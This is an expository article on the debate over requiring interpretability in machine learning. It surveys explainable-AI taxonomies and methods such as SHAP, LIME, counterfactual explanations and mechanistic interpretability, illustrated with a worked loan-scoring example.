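# Arguments against requiring interpretability in machine learning, and the explainable AI taxonomies they address

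## What the demand for interpretability is and where it came from

In machine learning, a model is interpretable if a person can understand it or its outputs. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have pressed hard for interpretability since about 2016, because machine learning models now help decide who gets a job, a loan or parole, and often nobody involved can follow how a model reached its answer. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to provide this understanding. Some of its critics think the demand for interpretability is itself confused or unnecessary, while others accept the demand but think the field has been meeting it in the wrong way.

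### Models and black boxes

A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as b: Xᵐ → Y. An input is a list of m features (say age, income and number of late payments), and Y is the set of possible answers (will repay, will not repay). A learning algorithm, not a programmer, produces b by looking for a function that fits past cases with known answers. Developers then test that function on other cases with known answers, and usually measure its success by how often it is right or by some variant of that count.

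Some learned functions are short enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and it works through these lines in order:

- A man aged 18 to 20: arrest.
- Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses: arrest.
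- Anyone with more than three priors: arrest.
- Everyone else: no arrest.

That is the whole model. Anyone can check that a 30-year-old with one prior offense falls through to the last line, or object to the use of age and sex. CORELS found this list by optimization, though it looks like a rule of thumb. Among all possible rule lists, the algorithm finds the one that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

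A neural network is also a function that an algorithm fitted to data, but its parts are numbers, called parameters or weights. The network multiplies the input features by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple curve. The results become the input to the next layer, which does the same. Networks with millions of weights are common, and a developer can print every weight. But unlike a condition such as "more than three priors", a single weight has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the weights before and after it. Working through one case by hand would only confirm that the arithmetic was right, and with ten million weights it would take nearly four months at one multiplication a second, day and night.

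How interpretable a model is depends on its size as well as its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Complexity is only one source of opacity. Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. Publishing the weights of a large network, by contrast, would only give readers a long list of numbers. Opacity also depends on the audience. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between developers who cannot follow the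 computation, scientists who see no domain knowledge in it, and lay users who cannot make everyday sense of it.

### Interpretable and explainable

Authors use the words "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms people can understand, and Guidotti and colleagues adopted much the same definition. Rudin instead calls a model interpretable if its makers have restricted its form so that people can use it directly, and uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to explain a black box. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions. That was still true in 2026, when Afroogh and colleagues found that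 some writers treated the words as synonyms, some distinguished them, and some combined them in phrases like "interpretable explanations".

The distinction between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is clearer than the vocabulary used for it. People can read an inherently interpretable model as it stands, because its designer limited what the learning algorithm could produce. CORELS, for example, considers only rule lists. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. For instance, a bank could use a neural network to judge loan applications and run a second program that varies one applicant's details, records how the network's output changes, and reports that debt mattered most. Guidotti and colleagues call producing such explanations "reverse engineering" and building readable models "transparent box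 design".

The bank's report describes the model, unlike the CORELS list, which is the model itself. The report is therefore only as good as its match with what the network computes. Researchers call this match faithfulness, and much of the dispute over explainable AI is about how poor it can be.

### The argument from incompleteness

A model's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone understands it, so the demand for interpretability needs another justification. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the best one, and they begin by conceding that many systems need no explanation, such as ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They exempt a system if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance errors have serious consequences, so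 it can only qualify through validation. On their view, then, high stakes do not by themselves create a need for explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the demand for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how designers have formalized the problem. A learning algorithm optimizes what its designers specify, typically the error on known cases, but they also care about other things, such as safety and fairness. When they can express one of these as a formula, they can optimize or test for it directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that research on fairness and privacy has flourished this way without needing interpretability. When designers can't write such a formula, a good test score doesn't show that the model meets the criterion, because the score measures only what was specified. But a person who can see the model's reasoning can still judge it against criteria that were never formalized.

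Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers tracking a missile may be unsure where it is, yet they can put numbers on their doubt and reason with those numbers. An incomplete formalization produces a bias that nobody has quantified. Doshi-Velez and Kim give five situations where this happens:

- Scientists want knowledge from a model, and nobody has a complete formal statement of what knowledge is.
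- A complex system has to be safe, and its makers cannot list every circumstance in which it might fail.
- People want a fair classifier, but their notion of fairness is too abstract to encode fully, or the data carry a bias that nobody thought of beforehand.
- The algorithm optimizes a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might aim at cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.
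- Two well-defined goals compete, such as privacy and accuracy, and nobody knows in advance how much of one the other will cost.

The argument is most persuasive in a medical case that Lipton recounts from work by Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. Test cases from the same records could not expose the problem, because the prediction was correct in those records. A doctor who could see that the model lowered its risk estimate for asthma would have spotted the problem at once.

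The argument is strong, but it supports a narrower demand than the one people often base on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one of several ways to make such gaps visible. They do not settle how much validation is enough to excuse a system from having to provide explanations. Inferring that a model is sound because its reasoning looks sound also requires an explanation that reports the model's actual reasoning. A plausible account of the pneumonia model that left out asthma would have made matters worse.

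### DARPA, the European regulation and the surveys

Early AI programs were less opaque because they drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. By the 1970s, researchers were working on how to explain such systems. The abbreviation XAI came later. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces it to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. By then, symbolic systems were losing ground because they cost too much to build and broke down in messy real conditions. Machine learning methods worked better, but they built their own internal representations, which people could not read.

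DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, told this history in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that made XAI a funded field. DARPA had formulated the programme in 2015. It published the call on 10 August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme's stated aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation to investigate some activity and needs to know why.

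The call described three strategies: altering deep neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, developing alternative models with a more readable structure, and probing any model from outside to infer an approximate account of it. It also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees the reverse. Rudin later objected that DARPA's chart of this trade-off was not based on any data. Although the call covered readable models, Afroogh and colleagues argue that the programme's main effect was to make post-hoc methods mainstream and inherently interpretable models an afterthought.

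Also in 2016, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and has clauses on automated decisions about individuals. Guidotti and colleagues read these clauses as introducing, "to some extent", a right to explanation, but noted that legal scholars disagreed about their scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited the coming regulation as a reason for urgency. The two initiatives reinforced each other, but DARPA wanted to help people who use a system, while the European clauses protect people affected by its decisions. An explanation that helps an analyst weigh a recommendation may be of little use to someone who was denied a loan.

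The literature on interpretability was already large by February 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years on Google Scholar. Surveys that tried to organize it began to appear in 2018, including one by Guidotti and colleagues in February, Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking inside the black-box* later that year, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* in 2019. By 2021 there were enough for Schwalbe and Finzel to write a survey of surveys. The early surveys present the demand for interpretability as widely accepted. Guidotti and colleagues wrote that "everybody agrees" on the urgency of putting a right to explanation into practice, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described explainability as a barrier facing the entire community.

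The cases behind this agreement are more mixed than its tone suggests. Guidotti and colleagues cite COMPAS and a study of 500,000 credit records in which three US credit bureaus gave 29% of consumers scores that differed by at least fifty points. Both involve undisclosed scoring methods, so secrecy may be the main obstacle. They also cite a program that a London medical school used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no data on ethnicity, but inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and birthplaces and marked down minorities and women. They acknowledge that this program need not have been a black box. Their evidence about complexity itself comes mostly from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to see can make a network label a tomato as a dog.

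### Critics of the demand and critics of the explanations

The dates mostly rule out the possibility that the critics were answering the surveys. Lipton's complaint that papers proclaim models interpretable without defining the word dates from a 2016 workshop, before any of the surveys above. Rudin's preprint is from November 2018, in the middle of the first wave. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) came after that wave had begun. A philosophy archive listed the paper in August 2019, and the journal issue is from 2020. Krishnan's target is the "widespread agreement" that machine learning has a black box problem and that the problem matters. The surveys record that agreement, but the paper is not aimed at any single one of them.

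Krishnan and Rudin want nearly opposite things, although Krishnan's title contains "against" and Rudin's contains "stop". Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is too imprecise to guide anyone, and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they can often get by other means. Rudin wants more interpretability than the field has been asking for, and rejects keeping a black box and attaching a post-hoc explanation to it. One of Rudin's proposals is to legally prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

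Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds the same split in medicine, where explainable AI is the predominant answer to opacity. Its two rivals are interpretability by design, which is Rudin's position, and reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies its outputs whether or not anyone can explain them. A reliabilist could approve a thoroughly tested neural network even when Rudin would insist on replacing it with an equally accurate rule list. Some recent critics borrow from both sides. Afroogh and colleagues would have experts verify a system's predictions instead of explaining them after the fact, which is close to reliabilism, but they also want researchers to keep studying how models work inside.

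## How surveys classify the methods of explainable AI

The main division in most surveys of explainable AI is between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, the same division that separates Rudin from most of the field. Surveys need further divisions because post-hoc explanations vary so much. For the same refused loan, one method returns a score for each input, another a small formula, and another a change that would have got the loan approved. An objection to one may not apply to the others.

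Most classifications use some version of four dividing lines:

- An explanation is either built into a readable model, like the CORELS rule list, or post-hoc.
- A local explanation covers one output, such as a single refusal. A global explanation covers the whole model.
- A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model, such as the weights of a neural network.
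- The output can be numbers, rules, text, pictures or example cases.

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. The only broad distinctions the papers share are timing, scope and dependence on model type. They differ much more in how they sort the explanations themselves.

These distinctions are mostly independent of each other. A decision tree with thousands of branches is a readable type of model, but nobody can understand it as a whole. A person can still trace one case through it, so it is interpretable locally but not globally. Some methods also fall between categories. DeepRED, which extracts rules from a neural network, uses the outputs of the network's layers but not its full architecture, so Schwalbe and Finzel class it as a hybrid of model-agnostic and model-specific.

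### How five surveys arrange the methods

Guidotti and colleagues start from the problem that a developer wants to solve. They define four:

- Model explanation: given a black box b and a dataset, find a readable model that imitates b on all inputs.
- Outcome explanation: give the reasons for b's answer in one case only.
- Inspection: produce a chart or text that shows some aspect of b's behavior, without building a readable stand-in. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.
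- Transparent box design: learn a readable model instead.

Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, is an example of model explanation. It grows a decision tree that imitates a neural network. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the remaining cases. Trepan can make up new cases and have the network label them, so it has plenty of data for choosing even the lowest splits. The finished tree is a global surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box across all inputs.

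Guidotti and colleagues judge such a surrogate by its accuracy, which is how closely its answers match the truth, and its fidelity, which is how closely they match the black box's answers. Copying the black box's mistakes therefore lowers a surrogate's accuracy but raises its fidelity. The survey's summary table, which reflects the field in early 2018, lists 54 methods. Of these, 22 explain whole models and only seven explain single outcomes.

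Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking inside the black-box*, which draws on 381 papers, has the simplest scheme. It sorts methods by the model's complexity (whether it is simple enough to read or needs a post-hoc method), by scope, and by whether they depend on the type of model.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who cover about 400 publications, subdivide both sides of the main division. They sort readable models into three levels of transparency taken from Lipton. A model is algorithmically transparent if people can analyze its behavior mathematically, decomposable if they can also understand every input, parameter and calculation, and simulatable if one person can think through the whole model. In this scheme, a model at one level also meets the requirements of the levels below it. Even a neural network is simulatable if it has only one unit.

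Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide post-hoc methods into text explanations, visualizations, local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification (their name for surrogate models) and feature relevance. They also define explainability relative to an audience, so a linear model that is transparent to a statistician may need a post-hoc chart before other people can use it.

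In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Vilone and Longo classified methods by five criteria: stage, scope, type of problem, type of input data and output format. In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021), they made output format the main division and sorted methods into numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed. Speith reports that they did this because different formats suit different people. Numbers, for instance, work better for experts than for laypeople.

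Schwalbe and Finzel drew on more than 50 surveys for *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which they organized by the steps of building an explanation system. A developer first defines the task and how readable the model has to be. The developer then chooses an explanation method based on its inputs, outputs, interactivity and any formal constraints, and finally chooses metrics, which differ in whether they need human judges or the full system in use.

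The most useful refinement in the taxonomy is the addition of two classes of model between the readable and the opaque. "Blended" models have some readable parts and some neural ones. "Self-explaining" models output an explanation along with each prediction. For example, the image classifier ProtoPNet compares patches of a new picture with stored patches from training pictures. It can explain the label "sparrow" by showing a stored sparrow beak that resembles the one in the new picture. ProtoPNet produces this explanation as it makes the prediction, rather than afterwards, but most of the network that computes the resemblance is still unreadable.

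These schemes cover largely the same methods and differ mainly in what they were meant to help readers do. Feature attribution, local surrogates and counterfactual explanations are the techniques that matter most for the arguments about explainable AI.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands + 0.2 × years at address − 1 × missed payments − 1.5

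The bank approves anyone who scores zero or above. One applicant has an income of 30,000, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment. The score is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.6, so the bank refuses. The average applicant has an income of 40,000, five years at the same address and half a missed payment, and scores 1.0.

This model is simple enough to understand in full without a post-hoc method, so a reader can see exactly what each method shows about it and what it leaves out.

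### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The shares usually add up to the difference between this output and an average one, which here is −0.6 − 1.0 = −1.6. The applicant earns 10,000 less than average, which contributes 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 points. Three fewer years at the address contribute −0.6, and half a missed payment more than average contributes −0.5, so years at the address has the largest effect.

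This was easy because the formula adds up its terms. Suppose instead that a missed payment counts double for anyone with less than three years at an address. To find how much the missed payment lowers the score, one could start with the average applicant and change one feature at a time. If missed payments go up from 0.5 to 1 while years at address is still five, the score falls by 0.5. If years at address is reduced to two first, the same change lowers the score by 1.0. The result depends on the order of the changes, and neither order is more correct.

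In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had solved the same problem for games in which several players earn a payoff together. His solution was to average over all the orders in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In the form that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives, the attribution of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

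where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when one knows only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output from learning feature j after the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Three features can be changed in six orders. Under the bank's original formula, each feature's contribution is the same in all six, so the Shapley values are the −0.5, −0.6 and −0.5 above, assuming the features vary independently of each other. In the version with double counting, if every feature not yet changed stays at its average, the missed payment lowers the result by 0.5 in three of the orders and by 1.0 in the other three, so its attribution is the average, −0.75.

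Shapley proved that this averaging formula is the only one that meets four conditions at once. The shares add up to the total (efficiency). Features that always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), and features that never contribute get zero (dummy). If one adds two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity). But the formula takes a lot of computation. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so software has to sample them or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

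The conditions determine the formula but not v, which involves choices that change the attributions, such as the choice of comparison group. If the bank compares the applicant with people who have an income of 30,000, three years at their address and no missed payments, the attributions become 0, −0.2 and −1.0. The missed-payments feature moves from joint last to first, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

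Correlated features raise another problem. Suppose the bank also records age but the model ignores it. Older people have usually lived at their address for longer, so knowing the applicant's age changes the expected score, and age receives part of the attribution for a decision it didn't affect. This doesn't violate the dummy condition, which applies to v and not to the model. A developer can avoid the problem by varying features as if they were independent, but this means testing the model on combinations that may never occur. Because there are so many such choices, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a taxonomy for this family of methods alone, with separate classifications of value functions and baselines and a checklist of what researchers should report.

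### Local surrogates

Trepan's tree imitates a network everywhere, which is hard to do with a small tree. A local surrogate only has to imitate the black box near one case. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. For a case x and a black box f, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

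πₓ gives each nearby case a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. L measures how badly g matches f, typically by adding up the squared differences between their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of features g uses. In practice, LIME creates many variations on x, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the results. It creates these variations by leaving out words in text or blanking out patches of pixels in images.

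Four cases are enough to fit a surrogate in the loan example. The applicant scores −0.6. Raising income by 2,000 gives −0.5, adding a year at the address gives −0.4, and removing the missed payment gives 0.4. A linear model that fits these four cases has weights of 0.05, 0.2 and −1 and a constant of −1.5, which is the bank's own formula. If the penalty allows all three features, the surrogate of a linear model always has that model's weights, so they are the same for every applicant, approved or refused.

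The weights also rank the features differently from the attributions. Missed payments has the largest weight and income the smallest. But the weights are rates per payment and per thousand of income, so income would have the largest weight if the bank measured it in millions. LIME users therefore usually rescale the features first, and the ranking then depends on the scale they choose.

LIME is meant for nonlinear models, where the size of the neighborhood affects the weights it gives. If the model counts missed payments double for people who have lived at their address only a short time, a surrogate fitted close to this applicant gives missed payments a weight of −2, while one fitted close to somebody with ten years at an address gives −1. A neighborhood wide enough to include both kinds of people gives a weight somewhere in between, which is incorrect for both.

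### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The loan has three that each alter a single feature. Either an income of 42,000 or five years at the address would bring the score to exactly zero, and having no missed payment would bring it to 0.4.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Surrogate weight | Change that brings approval |
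|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | −0.5 | 0.05 | raise to 42 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | raise to 5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | lower to 0 |

The attributions rank years at address first, but clearing the one missed payment would be more than enough for approval. Both results are correct. Attribution measures the distance from the average applicant, who has half a missed payment, so it counts only half of this applicant's one missed payment. The counterfactual measures the distance to the approval line, so it counts the full gain from having no missed payments, which is better than average. Conversely, income has an attribution of −0.5, but raising it to the average of 40,000 would only bring the score to −0.1, and the bank would still refuse.

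An applicant who read the attributions as advice might stay put for three more years. That would work, but only because the gap to the average happens to equal the shortfall. This is why researchers connect recourse, a person's ability to find out what to change to get a favorable decision in the future, more with counterfactuals than with attributions.

Counterfactuals pose their own problem because each decision has too many of them. An income of 36,000 and three and a half years at the address would also reach zero, as would countless other combinations. Schwalbe and Finzel collect the criteria researchers use to choose among them. A good counterfactual should resemble real cases, stay close to the original, change few features, require only changes the person can make, and respect cause and effect.

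Each criterion requires information that the model doesn't contain. Finding the smallest change requires someone to decide how many thousands of income count as much as one missed payment. The model also doesn't contain the fact that the applicant can't undo a missed payment and may have to wait until it drops off the record. The advice can also fail because one change causes another. If the applicant gets to 42,000 by taking a job in another city, years at address falls to zero, the score is −0.4, and the bank refuses again.

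### Why one method lands in different classes

Speith found four kinds of taxonomy. Functioning-based taxonomies sort methods by how they get information out of a model, for example by perturbing its inputs or by using its gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input). Result-based taxonomies sort methods by what they produce, such as feature importances, surrogate models or examples. Conceptual taxonomies classify each method along several separate dimensions, such as stage and scope, and Speith counts Vilone and Longo's among them. Mixed taxonomies, including that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, divide methods first by stage and model type, then by categories such as simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

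Speith thinks different kinds of taxonomy suit different readers. People who develop new methods, for instance, want to know how the existing ones function, while people choosing one for an application care more about results. Comparing taxonomies is difficult because they can classify the same method differently. Speith looked up seven popular methods and found LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification", "feature importance", "explaining with surrogates" and, by output format, "mixed".

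Much of the difference between surveys is only in naming, since "simplification" and "surrogate" mean the same thing here. The rest arises because the categories overlap. "Local" describes an explanation's scope, "visual" its presentation and "simplification" its result, so one method can fit several. LIME perturbs inputs near one case, fits a surrogate, uses it to estimate feature importances, and often displays them as a highlighted picture. It therefore belongs in all four categories of the typical mixed taxonomy, although the usual diagram suggests that a method goes into just one.

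Surveys sometimes classify the same method differently. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller put DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the network's structure and integrated gradients under perturbation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path of altered inputs, from a reference input to the real one, so both labels have some basis.

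Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that treats functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions, alongside stage, scope and model type, and lets a method have several entries in one dimension. The second is a searchable database of these entries for as many methods as possible. The third is a decision tree of practical questions to lead people to a suitable method, possibly with different trees for different fields.

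The combined taxonomy solves the problem with LIME, but people still disagree about what to enter in it for counterfactual explanations. The taxonomies that Speith reviewed put these under local explanations or under examples, while Speith proposes counting them as feature relevance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith's warning about misleading names but still classifies counterfactuals as example-based, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives them their own class.

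The loan example shows how all of these classifications can seem right. The counterfactual applicant, with an income of 30,000, two years at the address and no missed payments, is an example, and the difference between that applicant and the real one gives information about a feature. But classifying counterfactuals with attributions under "feature relevance" is the least helpful option, because it groups two techniques that can point the same applicant to different features.

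### Language models and mechanistic interpretability

The early surveys focused on classifiers, and the black boxes that Guidotti and colleagues list all sort cases into classes. Large language models, which generate text, have since become the most important black boxes. Researchers often study them through mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to work out which parts of a trained network carry out which steps of its computation, often by altering a part and seeing how the output changes.

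Papers disagree about how to classify mechanistic interpretability. Researchers do this work after training and need the network's internals, so *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) follows the older distinctions and classes it as post-hoc and model-specific. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead present it as a third variety, neither built in nor post-hoc.

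Whether mechanistic interpretability counts as "post-hoc" depends on how the term is defined. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* reserves it for methods that invent an account that correlates with the model's behavior, and contrasts these with the search for structure already in the network. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020) had defined post-hoc methods as ones that don't depend on the model's architecture, which would also exclude most mechanistic work. If the term only means "after training", mechanistic interpretability is plainly post-hoc.

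The choice of definition affects the arguments. Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation because the explanation is a second model that may not match the original. A claim about a network's internal mechanism can also be wrong, but researchers can test it by intervening on that mechanism. They can't test a surrogate this way, because it only copies the network's outputs. So knowing that a method is called "post-hoc" isn't enough to tell whether Rudin's objection applies.

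Authors also disagree about the scope of mechanistic explanations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) equates them with global explanations. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists two mechanistic methods as local: ROME, which locates and edits a fact stored in a language model, and ACDC, which searches for the part of a network that performs a given task. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats mechanistic explanations as a third level, alongside local and global ones.

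All three are partly right, because a mechanistic finding typically covers one kind of task, which is more than a single output and less than the whole model. Sokol and Flach, whose list of more than 30 dimensions Speith discusses, had already proposed an intermediate scope called "cohort", which fits such findings better than either extreme. ROME is hard to classify for another reason. It changes the model, and post-hoc methods are supposed to leave the model unchanged.

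Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. *Towards Transparent AI* puts these explanations in a new stage, "prompt-time", because they appear when a user asks for them. The nearest class in the older schemes is Schwalbe and Finzel's self-explaining models. Neither label indicates whether the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

Researchers haven't settled on a replacement for the old schemes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has four classes that run roughly from the outside of a model to the inside:

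- Behavioral methods relate inputs to outputs.
- Attributional methods measure the influence of each input.
- Concept-based methods test what the inner layers represent.
- Mechanistic methods look for the algorithm.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups methods into attention-based, gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based. It says that the field has no universal taxonomy and that these groups overlap, as they do, because gradients are one way to compute attributions. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists post-hoc explainability, mechanistic interpretability, human-centric explainability, and "Applications and Challenges" side by side, though only two of these are kinds of method. Four years after Speith's review, taxonomies still mixed different sorts of categories on one level.

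### What a taxonomy can settle

Classification helps rule out methods that don't fit. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor can't see inside the model, so it needs a model-agnostic method. Speith cites a suggestion by Langer and colleagues that people affected by a decision will mostly want local explanations, while regulators who care about discrimination in general will want global ones. Guidotti and colleagues also consider the time available, since someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone reviewing a loan. The loan example supports a similar rule, that a person who wants to know what to change should get a counterfactual rather than an attribution.

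These taxonomies classify a method by the kind of output it produces, whether or not the output is correct or anyone understands it. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the works they reviewed had tested how long people take to understand an explanation. Their fidelity score measures whether a surrogate gives the same answers as the black box. The surrogate could do so for different reasons, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is correct or that people understand it.

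Speith suggests adding the degree of fidelity as another dimension, and expects model-specific methods to do better on it because they use the model's internals. That would help, but a method's fidelity, unlike its scope, varies with the model and the settings. LIME reproduces the bank's original formula perfectly. If the formula counts missed payments double for some people, LIME can be right or wrong depending on the width of the neighborhood. Any entry for LIME in a fidelity column would therefore have to specify both the model and the settings.

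*Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) argues that existing taxonomies rest mainly on subjective preferences, and derives its own classes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by how their parts combine. It defines a method as intrinsic if the model's parameters and the explanations develop together during training, and as post-hoc if it extracts explanations from a model that is already trained. These definitions are more exact than those in the surveys, but they don't make a post-hoc method's explanations any more accurate.

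*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades methods on a five-tier scale by the strength of the evidence for them. The lowest tier requires the model to predict well and the interpretation to match the model's logic and be useful for a specific task. Higher tiers require review by independent experts, stable results under small changes, and tests on dozens of datasets. The top tier requires the interpretation to lead to a new experiment or intervention that confirms it.

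Sanchez and Yu's model case is iterative random forests, a method that finds combinations of features that recur across a large collection of decision trees. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists judged candidate gene interactions without knowing which ones the method had ranked highest and which were mid-ranked or random. The method's good grade is weak evidence for the scale, since Sanchez and Yu say that work on the method inspired the scale. But the method could have failed the blind review, and none of the surveys classifies methods by whether they pass such a test.

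## The argument that interpretability has no settled meaning

Papers on machine learning often call a model interpretable without defining the term. In 2016 Lipton asked whether this was because everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or because there was no agreed definition and claims about which models were interpretable only sounded scientific. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that there was no agreed definition. The first half of Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* argues further that, without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a proposed definition is good.

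Together the two papers support the following argument:

1. Researchers use "interpretable" for several different properties of models.
2. A model can have one of these properties and lack another.
3. Nobody has an accepted account of which property people need when they ask for interpretability.
4. So nobody can check the bare claim that a model is interpretable, because it could refer to any of these properties.
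5. Nobody can assess a formal definition of interpretability either, because there is no agreed concept to compare it with.

The rule lists that CORELS learns illustrate the last step. One could define the more interpretable of two lists as the one with fewer rules. That definition is exact, but it suits someone who wants to memorize the whole list, not someone who wants to know what each condition means. It also provides no basis for deciding which of them wants the right thing.

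Lipton concludes, more mildly than Krishnan, that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first fix a specific definition. They can then show directly that a model is transparent. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose. This would make individual claims checkable, but it wouldn't show that anyone had picked the right definition, which is what Krishnan doubts.

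### Three senses of transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues took their three levels of transparency from Lipton, who had presented them as three separate senses of the word. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's version, means that people understand how the learning algorithm behaves during training and can, for example, prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

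A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints. Anyone can get a prediction from it by answering 20 questions, but reading all the endpoints at one a second would take twelve days. Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the work a single prediction takes. The tree is decomposable as long as its questions are meaningful, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Its training is only partly transparent. The usual algorithm picks the best question at each point in turn, which is easy to follow but doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. Changing a few training cases can also change the top question and everything below it.

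A linear model with 5,000 inputs needs 5,000 multiplications for each prediction, which would take a person 83 minutes at one a second, and nobody can keep that many weights in mind. But each weight has a plain meaning. It is how much the score changes if that input goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. People also understand the training well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution, although a model with more inputs than training cases needs a penalty on large weights to guarantee this.

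A neural network with three inputs, one layer of four units and one output has 16 weights and a few constants, so a person could compute a prediction by hand in a few minutes. But each unit responds to a mixture of, say, age, income and missed payments that has no name. The result of training can also depend on the network's random starting weights, and Lipton notes that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning methods would work on a new problem.

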